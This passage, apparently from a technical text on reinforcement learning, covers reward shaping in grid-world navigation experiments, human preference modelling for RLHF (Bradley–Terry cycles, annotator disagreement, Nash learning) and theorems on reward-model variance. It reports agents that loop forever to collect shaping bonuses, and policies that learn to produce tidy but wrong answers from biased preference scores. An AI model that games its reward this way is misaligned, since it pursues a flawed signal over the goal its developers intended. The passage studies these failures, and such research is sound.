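In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) ran such experiments on two small navigation tasks. Each uses a nine-by-nine grid, with the start and the goal near opposite corners. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening lies across the grid. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava with one opening replaces the wall, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. The layout changes every episode. The reward for reaching the goal is between 0.1 and 1, with more for arriving sooner, and an episode stops after 324 steps.

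The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of the grid around it, either seven by seven or five by five squares. It learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state, so that actions can be evaluated before the episode ends. Each run lasted three million steps with γ = 0.99.

Only the reward differed between the conditions:

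- The sparse reward alone.
- A straight-line potential, equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by that distance at the start.
- A shortest-path potential, which is the same except that it uses the length of the shortest route around walls and lava.
- A naive bonus, which pays for any reduction in straight-line distance and charges nothing for an increase.
- The straight-line potential with an extra reduction next to lava.
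- The shortest-path potential plus 1.

They ran the first three conditions on both tasks with both views, the naive bonus on both tasks with the larger view, and the last two conditions on one task each. They did ten runs per combination, 160 in total. They fixed the main comparisons and statistical tests before starting, but added the last condition after seeing earlier results.

Their main measure was the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average success rate over the whole of training. The averages over ten runs were:

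| Task and view | Sparse reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one by 0.39 with the larger view and 0.34 with the smaller. It beat the sparse reward by 0.27 with the larger view, which was barely significant (p = 0.0499, after correcting for multiple comparisons), and by 0.35 with the smaller, which was clearer (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential was no better than having no bonus.

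The sparse-reward runs suggest why. Late in training with the larger view, fewer than 2% of episodes ended in lava, but 22% ran out of time, and in 88% of those the agent never got past the lava line. The agents had learned to avoid the lava but not to find the opening. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening, while the straight-line potential often rises toward the lava. With the straight-line potential, 23% of episodes ran out of time on the near side of the lava, compared with 6% with the shortest-path potential.

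On SimpleCrossing, agents with the larger view already learned well from the sparse reward, so shaping could add little. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential averaged 0.12 lower than the sparse reward, a statistically clear difference (p = 0.002). The shortest-path potential averaged 0.29 lower, but that difference was much less certain (p = 0.22) because it came mostly from three runs that failed completely.

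All 20 runs with the naive bonus failed, and nearly every test episode ended in a loop, like the bicycle's. An agent that steps back and forth between two squares needs six actions per cycle, including turns, and earns up to about 0.118 per cycle, which has a discounted value of about 2.0 if repeated forever. Walking directly to the goal earns less than 1 in task reward and less than 1 in bonuses, so looping was about as good as finishing, or better. The naive bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential, so the failure came from not penalizing the agent for moving away from the goal.

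### Why the agents walked into lava

Early in training, shaping made the agents more likely to die. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava under the sparse reward, 28.9% under the shortest-path potential and 53.3% under the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted this from the rule that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. Their potentials are −1 at the start and rise toward 0 at the goal, but lava also ends the episode, so its potential is 0 too. Halfway to the goal, where the straight-line potential is −0.5, stepping into lava earns a bonus of 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best possible step toward the goal.

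Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task reward distinguishes these outcomes, and dying is never the best policy. But a new agent hasn't learned this. As with Wiewiora's Q-learners, a critic that outputs 0 everywhere under the shaped reward has the same effect as a critic that outputs Φ under the original one. The agent therefore starts out as if being alive were worth about −0.5 and being dead were worth 0. It has to unlearn that estimate before it can benefit from whatever the potential gets right.

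Lowering the potential of the squares next to lava didn't help. It discourages the agent from approaching the lava, but it also increases the bonus for stepping into the lava from those squares, and the agent has to pass through some of them because the opening is in the same row as the lava. The early death rate (56.3%) and the learning curve were about the same as without the change.

Adding a constant to the potential might work better. If potentials are positive during the episode, any step that ends the episode is penalized. This discourages stepping into lava, but it also removes most of the reward for reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried adding 1 to the shortest-path potential, but only on the task without lava, so they didn't test whether it prevents deaths.

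### Loops without an explanation

They tried the constant because three of the ten SimpleCrossing runs with the smaller view and the shortest-path potential had failed. In almost every episode, those three agents went in loops until time ran out. The other seven learned well.

One possible cause is that the bonus can reward an agent for staying where it is. Doing so earns γ·Φ(s) − Φ(s), or −0.01·Φ(s), which is positive when the potential is negative. At the starting square this is 0.01 per step. Discounting limits the total, but without discounting it grows with every step, up to about 3.24 over a full episode at that distance. PPO gives more weight to rewards soon after an action rather than working directly with the discounted return of a whole episode, and in these runs the software also rescaled rewards according to their observed size. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time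 collected 2.5 to 2.8 in undiscounted reward, more than the 2.1 for an episode that reached the goal.

Adding 1 to the potential penalizes standing still instead of rewarding it. Agents still looped about as often as before, which suggests that the reward for standing still had not caused the loops. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the average area under the learning curve was 0.61, compared with 0.94 for the sparse reward. As expected, the added constant also nearly cancels the reward for reaching the goal on a twelve-square route, where the bonus for the final step is about −0.92.

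The cause of the loops is unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two possible causes but tested neither. The critic may be unable to learn the shaped values when the agent's view is small, because those values depend on the agent's position on a map the critic can't see. Rescaling the rewards may also cause the loops. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) includes reward rescaling among the features of modern training under which the classical guarantee needs extra conditions.

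The study is also limited to two small grids and one PPO configuration, which wasn't tuned separately for each reward. With ten runs per condition, the margins of error are wide, especially when a few runs fail completely. The study found no sign that shaping helps more when the agent sees less, but the margins were too wide to rule it out. The potentials also come from the full map, so the shortest-path potential gives the agent information about the opening as well as more frequent rewards. Giving the critic the shortest-path distance directly could separate these two effects. The potential was left in place at the time limit, contrary to Grześ's rule, but this hardly affects which policy is best because discounting reduces the potential to about 4% of its size after 324 steps.

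### When shaping is worth the trouble

Laidlaw and colleagues offer a way to tell which tasks need help. They collected 155 deterministic environments, mostly Atari games and other video-game levels, and calculated the exact value of every action. In 104 of them, an agent could behave optimally by always choosing the action that would give the highest average return if it acted at random afterwards. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

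They turned this observation into a simple algorithm. At each step it tries every sequence of the next k actions, completes each one several times with random play, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. The effective horizon combines k with the number of random completions needed to identify a best action. They proved that the number of samples the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon, not with the full length of the task. In most of their environments the effective horizon is much shorter than the task, which explains why training in them is feasible.

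The task with 20 choices shows why the number of completions matters. After a correct first choice, random play succeeds once in 524,288 attempts, and after a wrong one it never succeeds. The right action therefore does better under random play, but the agent would need hundreds of thousands of attempts to detect the difference, and the effective horizon is about as long as the task. Bonuses along the way can help most in such tasks. In SimpleCrossing with the larger view, the sparse reward was already enough.

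Laidlaw and colleagues report that the effective horizon can predict the effects of reward shaping. However, the cancelling sum implies that a potential with a value of zero at every ending can't change the effective horizon. Such a potential subtracts the same amount from every return that starts in a given state, so an algorithm that compares the returns of completed runs finds the same differences. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) similarly observes that, when rewards are sparse, all episodes that miss the goal still have the same return under this rule. Its method therefore leaves the potential in place at the end, giving up the guarantee to try to speed up learning.

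A designer who keeps the guarantee can still speed up learning, but only if the algorithm learns from individual steps, as Q-learning and PPO with its critic do. A perfect critic would cancel the bonus exactly, so shaping helps PPO while the critic is still inaccurate.

Bonuses that aren't potential-based lack the guarantee, but they can also teach well. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write such bonuses for tasks like DoorKey, where an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. On an eight-by-eight grid, the agent succeeded 2.3% of the time without bonuses and 97.6% after the model had revised them using results from short training runs. But bonuses that the model wrote in a single attempt sometimes lowered success, from 99.8% to 85.3% on a five-by-five grid and from 64.4% to 38.2% on a task with a gap in a line of lava.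 The two most common faults were flooding the agent with reward and misunderstanding how the environment worked. Potential-based bonuses would have left the best policy unchanged, though some designers change it on purpose.

### Shaping a language model's reward

In RLHF, the reward model usually scores only the finished output. To apply shaping, treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action, and the prompt x together with the tokens so far as the state. The reward is 0 until the output y is complete, and then it is the reward model's score r(x, y). The designer chooses a potential for the prompt and for every partial output, and sets it to zero for finished outputs. Without discounting, the bonuses for an output of three tokens are

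[Φ(x, y₁) − Φ(x)] + [Φ(x, y₁, y₂) − Φ(x, y₁)] + [0 − Φ(x, y₁, y₂)] = −Φ(x).

The same cancellation works for any length, so the shaped score of an output is

r(x, y) − Φ(x).

Every output to the same prompt loses the same amount, Φ(x). This leaves the policy-gradient update unchanged, because the baseline, which is the average score for the prompt, also falls by Φ(x). The penalty for drifting from the starting policy doesn't depend on the scores, so it doesn't change either. If a trainer used no baseline, or one average for all prompts, the constant could make the updates more or less noisy, but a separate average for each prompt would reduce the noise directly.

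This kind of shaping also can't help if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, because subtracting a constant doesn't spread them out. A designer could leave a nonzero potential on finished outputs, which would make the shaped score r(x, y) + Φ(x, y) − Φ(x). That changes the differences between the outputs' scores, but only because Φ(x, y) has become part of the reward, so the best policy may change too.

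Shaping can help if the intermediate steps are scored and the training method uses each step's score separately. Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution to a maths problem and makes a mistake in step three. A single score for the whole solution penalises all ten steps equally. If the potential estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, it might fall from 0.8 to 0.1 at step three. That step receives −0.7, while steps that leave the estimate unchanged receive 0.

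How much this helps depends on how the trainer assigns credit. If each step gets credit for all rewards from then on, the bonuses add up to minus the potential just before the step, so the potential acts as a separate baseline for each step. This leaves the average update unchanged but makes updates less noisy if the potential's estimates are good. If each step gets credit mainly for its own bonus, feedback is more precise, but an inaccurate potential will push the policy in the wrong direction until a critic learns to correct it.

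## Human comparisons that no single score can fit

Shaping adds to a reward that already states the goal. In RLHF, developers first have to build that reward from people's choices between pairs of answers, and sometimes no reward fits the choices.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

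P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Under this model, the probability of choosing A over B is 50% when their scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. The log-odds of a choice with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the model sets the log-odds of choosing A equal to r(A) − r(B).

### The cycle condition

If you go around a cycle of comparisons, from A to B to C and back to A, the model's log-odds add up to

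[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

If the log-odds of people's actual choices don't sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, no scores fit them exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) also proves that if every cycle does sum to zero, some set of scores fits exactly, provided the comparisons are connected and no pair is unanimous. One answer gets a score of 0, and every other answer gets the sum of the log-odds along a chain of comparisons that links it to the first. Two different chains from the same answer form a cycle, which sums to zero, so both chains give the same score.

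This condition requires more than a consistent ranking. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. The model then requires 88% to prefer A to C. If only 73% do, the cycle sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and no scores fit, even though the majorities consistently rank the options A, B, C. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) makes the general point that data can depart from the model without containing a cycle of majorities.

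### Three groups and a flat reward

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, so each comparison has log-odds of ln 2, and the cycle sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

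If the data contain all three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall, as equal scores predict.

Equal scores give a policy no push towards any of the answers, so training leaves it where it began.

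If the developers never ask anyone to compare C with A, the data won't show the problem. Scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for A, B and C then fit the remaining comparisons perfectly. But they also predict that 80% of people prefer A to C, when two thirds prefer C.

### Telling a failure to express from a failure to teach

A reward can also be flat because it gives nearly equal scores to the few answers that the current policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks all possible answers correctly. Such a reward fails to teach, and an investigator couldn't distinguish this case from the three-group case from the scores alone.

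The raw comparisons show whether the model fits. If it does, the votes between answers with close scores will also be close to even. In the three-group case, the scores predict even votes, but the real votes split two to one.

Chance alone makes cycle sums from real votes differ from zero, so the investigator needs to know how large a difference to expect. Xing fits the Bradley–Terry model, simulates new votes from it many times and checks whether the real votes contain more cyclic structure than the simulated ones. A training experiment can then confirm the diagnosis. If the reward expresses the goal, a policy that starts with a fair chance of producing the high-scoring answers should learn to prefer them. With the three groups, no starting policy helps, because all the answers score the same.

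A 50–50 split in votes needs a further check because it can come from three quite different populations, as *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows. Everyone may choose at random, half the people may always choose A while the other half always choose B, or everyone may consider the answers tied and toss a coin because the form doesn't allow ties. Anonymous votes look the same in all three populations, however many the developers collect.

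Asking the same people again reveals a lasting split. Code a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and let τ be the variance, across people, of each person's average vote. Then

(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with their own earlier vote) = τ / 2.

For a fully lasting split, the difference is 50% − 0%, so τ is 1. For both random choices and hidden ties, τ is 0, but letting people abstain distinguishes the two. Random choices call for averaging out the noise, lasting splits for personalising the answers, and hidden ties for asking for more information. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, only the combination of repeated questions and abstentions reliably identified the right response.

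Asking people the same question twice would also show what causes a cycle. Two people drawn at random from the three groups disagree about a given pair 44% of the time, but nobody disagrees with their own earlier vote. The same vote totals could come from a single population in which everyone chooses at random with two-to-one odds around the cycle, but those people would contradict their own earlier votes 44% of the time.

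Response times may also help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response time revealed a little about the size of the gap, more than a single choice, which revealed almost nothing. This was a visual task, and nobody has shown that response times are as informative when people judge a language model's answers.

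### What the best fit recovers

Training produces scores even when none fit the comparisons exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the true probabilities meet the cycle condition, a flexible enough reward model with unlimited data recovers them exactly for the pairs that people compared. If they don't, the scores depend on which pairs the developers chose to collect.

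The best-fitting scores can put the wrong answer first. In an example from Xing, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0 to people who have considered them fully. In quick comparisons, 52.5% prefer A to B, 52.5% prefer A to C and 62.2% prefer B to C. Each majority prefers the better answer, but the log-odds are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, so the sum around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. When votes are close to even and all three pairs are equally common, the best fit subtracts about a third of this sum from each step. A's lead of 0.1 over B becomes a deficit of about 0.07, and the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C.

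Votes like these can arise because some differences are easier to notice than others. Xing models the log-odds as

log-odds = default + attention × (difference in considered value).

The default covers habits and the order in which people see the answers. In the example there is no default, but attention is 0.5 for B against C, 0.1 for A against B and 0.05 for A against C. A might contain a careful argument that takes time to check, while C might have an obvious flaw that people spot mainly when they see it next to B.

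Collecting more votes is an inefficient way to make up for voters' inattention. The number of votes needed to tell which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so if attention falls to a tenth, developers need about a hundred times as many votes. If they don't know how attentive the voters were, they can't tell from the votes whether the difference in value between two answers is small or is large but voters missed it.

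The reversal happens because, when all pairs are equally common, the best fit ranks answers by their average win rate. A wins 52.5% of its comparisons, while B averages almost 55%, winning 47.5% against A and 62.2% against C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same kind of ranking in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If one kind of user values the first answer at 6 and the second at 1, and another kind values them at 3 and 9, DPO prefers the second answer. Adding a third answer that both kinds value at 2 makes DPO prefer the first.

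Scores can fit people's votes exactly and still lose how strongly people feel. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90% of users value one answer at 1 and the alternative at 0.5, while the other 10% find the first answer offensive and value it at −10. The offensive answer has an average value of −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the alternative, but it gets about 56% of the votes. Because two answers can't form a cycle, scores can fit these votes exactly, but they rank the offensive answer first. *The Sign Estimator* makes the general point that when people disagree, the standard fit gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

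### Why pairs of answers hide groups of people

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that if each person makes only one choice between two answers, even infinitely many people's choices can't reveal how preferences vary. The proof uses an example in which half of all users like long answers and the other half dislike them just as much. The votes split evenly between any two answers, so they don't show whether users feel strongly about length, feel mildly about it or don't care.

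Chidambaram and colleagues propose showing people three answers and asking for their favourite. Suppose half the users score answers 2 points higher with each step from short to medium to long, and the other half score them 2 points lower. Then 44% choose the short answer, 44% the long one and only 12% the medium one. If users didn't care about length, each answer would get a third of the choices. If scores are weighted sums of an answer's features and the answers vary enough, such choices reveal the full distribution of preferences.

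Asking people to pick their favourite of three answers can fail to reveal a disagreement. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each answer gets a third of the votes, as it would if everyone were indifferent and chose at random. Complete rankings would reveal the groups, because only three of the six possible orders would appear.

### A perfect fit to a habit

The cycle condition can hold when the scores are wrong. Suppose annotators tend to favour tidy formatting when they are in a hurry. They compare three answers:

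| Answer | Considered value | Bonus for formatting | Fitted score at attention 0.5 | Fitted score at attention 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, plain | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Partly accurate, tidy | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Wrong, very tidy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When attention is low, the scores can fit every comparison exactly yet rank the answers in reverse order of their considered value. Xing proves that an exact fit exists whenever attention is the same for every pair and the habit amounts to a fixed bonus for each answer. The order of two answers reverses only if the gap between their bonuses is larger than attention times the gap between their considered values. A test for cycles doesn't detect the reversal, and collecting more votes only confirms the scores. A policy may learn quickly from these scores, but it will learn to produce neatly formatted wrong answers.

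Developers could expose the habit by having some annotators judge the same pairs with more time or better tools. If attention rises to 2, the order of the scores reverses. But greater care won't reveal every misunderstanding. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so the developers would have to ask them what they mean by the word.

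### How common cycles and lasting disagreement are

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing started with 57,477 of its votes, then removed ties and pairs of models that were rarely compared, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The cyclic part, which no single score can fit, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score per model was correct. Chance would produce a share that large less than 1% of the time.

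The misfit was small. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, partly because of sampling noise, compared with 0.082 bits in the three-group example. No single cycle stood out, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins. The votes also compare whole models across many prompts, so they don't show how often people's preferences between individual answers to one prompt form a cycle.

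Language models' choices can be cyclic too, which matters when developers use a model's judgements in place of people's. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as the result of mixing several orderings, each consistent on its own.

Disagreement between people is much easier to find than cycles. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. After setting aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, it found opposing preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs, it traced most of the disagreement to matters of taste or ambiguous prompts. Answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the answers played a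 part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

Averages can hide such disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that expert and crowd majorities chose opposite winners in 9.2% of MultiPref comparisons, yet both groups' preferences produced the same ranking of the six language models that wrote the answers. The disagreement didn't change the ranking, but it can affect a reward model, which learns from the individual comparisons.

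People who disagree about a comparison may agree if they repeat it later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of them. When the original preference was slight, the figure was 59%, not much better than chance.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Across PRISM, annotators' ratings of nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, less consistent annotators rated the prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so their inconsistency doesn't simply average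 out.

Nobody yet knows how much of the measured disagreement is lasting. Calculating this requires measuring, on the same questions, how much people disagree with each other and how much each person disagrees with themselves. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets rarely include two judgments of the same answer by the same person.

### Comparing answers directly

One alternative to a score is a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first. It can represent any set of pairwise probabilities, including ones that form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) adds that a preference model depends much less than a reward model on which answers developers collected.

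A preference model doesn't identify a best answer, so training needs a new objective. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each produce an answer and the preference model determines the winner. For the three equal groups, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C each a third of the time.

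The equilibrium policy is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. If the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of users, A gets the highest fitted score by a tiny margin. Without a penalty for drifting, a policy that maximises the score then always answers A, although 66% of users prefer C to A. The equilibrium policy gives A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%.

In the earlier examples, the two methods choose as follows:

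| Example | Highest fitted score | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups | Three-way tie | Each answer a third of the time |
| A is best, but attention is uneven | B | A |
| Slight majority preference, offended minority | The offensive answer | The offensive answer |
| Habit of favouring tidy answers | The wrong, very tidy answer | The wrong, very tidy answer |

The equilibrium correctly picks A in the uneven-attention example because A wins a majority against both rivals. It can't fix the last two examples, because the votes favour the wrong answer. A designer may not want a mixture for the three groups either, since each user gets their favourite answer only a third of the time, whereas a system that knew the user's group could give it every time.

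Training for an equilibrium is harder than maximising a score, because the reward for an answer depends on the opponent. If most of the policy's answers are A, C earns the most. Once the policy switches to C, B earns the most, and the policy can keep cycling without settling. Many methods for such games converge only if you average all the past policies, which takes a lot of memory with large language models.

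Munos and colleagues avoid this with the Nash-MD algorithm. For each prompt, the current policy produces one answer, and a blend of the current and starting policies produces a competing answer. The preference model's probability that the first answer wins is the reward for a policy-gradient update. They prove that, in the simple case where the policy stores a separate probability for each answer, the latest policy converges to an equilibrium of a version of the game that penalises drifting from the starting policy.

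Progress is also harder to measure, since a policy's win rate against itself is always 50%. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses a duality gap, which is zero only at equilibrium, but computing it involves finding the strongest possible opponent.

The preference model itself is expensive if it has to process every pair. Comparing eight answers with one another takes 28 runs, while a reward model needs eight. General preference models, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on, reduce this cost by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. A fixed formula then combines two lists into the log-odds. With two numbers per answer, the formula can be

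log-odds(A over B) = 0.8 × (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

If A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of about 0.69, which reproduces the three-group votes. Swapping the two answers in a comparison reverses the sign, as it should. Comparing eight answers now takes only eight runs and some arithmetic, but the policy still has to learn by playing against an opponent.

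### Scores that record disagreement

Another approach gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer, so that a divisive answer can have the same mean as a bland one but a larger variance. On MultiPref, their model and a standard reward model each picked the answer people preferred about 66% of the time. Their model was better at telling divisive pairs from pairs that people agreed on, scoring 0.615 compared with 0.458 for the standard model, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5.

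A model that gives each answer a normal distribution of scores can't express the three-group cycle, because an answer wins more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher, and means can't form a cycle. Training the model also requires each annotator's judgement, which developers often discard after taking a majority vote. A policy-gradient update still requires one number per answer, so developers must either decide how much to penalise variance or leave divisive prompts out of training.

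A separate score for each group can express the cycle, because it keeps the three rankings apart. Chidambaram and colleagues use each annotator's choices to estimate which group that person belongs to, and train one language model per group. Users whose group is known can then get their group's model. For everyone else, a second stage trains a single policy to minimize the worst-off group's loss, measured against that group's own model. With three groups, developers must train and store three models before the second stage, and the annotators' choices must contain enough information to tell the groups apart.

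## An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

A score can put every pair of answers in the right order and still teach a language model very slowly. Razin and colleagues explain this by separating two properties of a reward model. Accuracy, which most reward-model benchmarks measure, is the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the ground-truth reward. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are across the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce:

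reward variance = sum over outputs of π(output) · (score − average score)²

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinking the gaps between them almost to nothing doesn't change accuracy. But the variance of the scores falls with the square of the gaps. The variance also depends on the policy, because the variance and the average score both weight each output by its probability. Outputs that the policy almost never produces therefore have almost no effect on the variance.

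### Scale and separation

Suppose a policy produces three outputs to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Output | Probability | True reward | Flat reward | Misordered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The flat reward ranks all three pairs correctly. The misordered reward puts the second output above the third, so its accuracy is two thirds. The variances are 0.000045 for the flat reward and 0.2025 for the misordered one.

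Under the softmax update, each output's logit moves by η · π · (score − average score). A small step therefore raises the average true reward by about η times

sum of π² · (score − average score) · (true reward − average true reward).

The average is 0.25 for the true reward, 0.005 for the flat reward and 0.35 for the misordered one. The sums are

flat: 0.36 × 0.005 × 0.25 + 0.09 × 0.005 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.015 × 0.75 = 0.000675

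misordered: 0.36 × 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.09 × 0.65 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.04725

(The first term in each is a product of two negative differences.) At the start, the true reward rises 70 times as fast under the less accurate reward model. Two thirds of that rise comes from making the worthless first output less likely, which is correct under either reward. Later, the less accurate model's mistake about the other two outputs matters. Without a drift penalty, it eventually leads the policy to give the second output every time, for a true reward of 0.5, while the accurate but flat reward leads, very slowly, to a true reward of 1.

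Most of the difference in speed is due to scale. Multiplying the flat reward by 50 gives (0, 0.5, 1), which is the true reward itself, and training with the misordered reward is then only 1.4 times as fast. The remaining advantage comes from the gap in reward between the two outputs that the policy produces most often, which is 1 under the misordered reward and only 0.5 under the true reward.

The reward's scale also matters when training penalises drift from the starting policy. Each output's probability under the best policy is then its starting probability times e^(score/λ), where λ is the penalty constant, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 0.05, the best policy under the flat reward has an average true reward of about 0.30, and longer training can't raise the average above that.

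Stretching the scores doesn't always help. Suppose the policy produces a fourth, even better output once in a million attempts. The reward model scores it 1 and still scores the others 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The scores are in the right order and already run from 0 to 1, but the true reward rises as slowly as before because the policy almost never produces the fourth output.

### Three theorems about training time

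Razin and colleagues study how long it takes to raise the average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount, with time measured as the learning rate times the number of updates. Their Theorem 1 covers any language model that uses the softmax rule to choose each token. The time is at least

constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

This holds for both the true reward and the reward used in training, with or without a drift penalty. The constant is smaller for longer outputs and for models whose logits respond more strongly to changes in their parameters. Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its original value makes the minimum time ten times as long.

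The power of one third comes from dividing the outputs into two sets. Outputs with scores within some distance c of the average can add at most a constant multiple of c to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the other outputs have a total probability of at most the variance divided by c², which limits what they can add. Setting c to the cube root of the variance makes both limits proportional to that cube root. Training that starts with a small gradient could still be fast if the gradient grew quickly, so the rest of the proof shows that a low variance can grow only slowly.

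Theorems 2 and 3 concern tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every output, like the one in the example. For these policies, the minimum time grows as one over the square root of the variance. Under the flat reward, raising the true reward from 0.25 to 0.5 takes at least 35 units of time, or 3,500 updates at a learning rate of 0.01.

According to Theorem 2, every starting policy has a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The accurate model ranks all the outputs correctly but keeps their scores within a very narrow band. The inaccurate model gives a score of 1 to one output that is much better than the policy's average, and gives all the others scores near 0 in the wrong order. Only pairs that include the chosen output can be in the right order, so with a thousand outputs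 the accuracy is at most 0.2%. The policy still moves to the chosen output, in a time roughly inversely proportional to that output's starting probability.

Razin and colleagues note that the accurate reward model could also give a high score to an output that the policy is unlikely to produce, as in the four-output example, so the problem isn't only the scale of the narrow band. They also prove a version of the theorem for almost any two levels of accuracy. At nearly every level, some reward models teach quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models teach poorly.

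Theorem 3 states that the best reward model can depend on the language model. Suppose two outputs, A and B, are both good. One reward model gives 1 to A and −1 to everything else, and a second gives 1 to B and −1 to everything else. A policy that often produces A and almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces B and almost never A. All the policies start with the same average true reward, so the result doesn't depend on one being better than another.

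These results apply to policy gradients. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a language model produces N outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, with no further training. Only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. With N = 4, the flat reward in the example gives an average true reward of 0.61, and the misordered one gives 0.49.

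All three theorems assume that training uses exact gradients in very small steps. Real training estimates gradients from a few sampled outputs, and a neural network's logits, unlike those of a tabular policy, aren't independent. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the predictions on real language models.

### Six reward models for one policy

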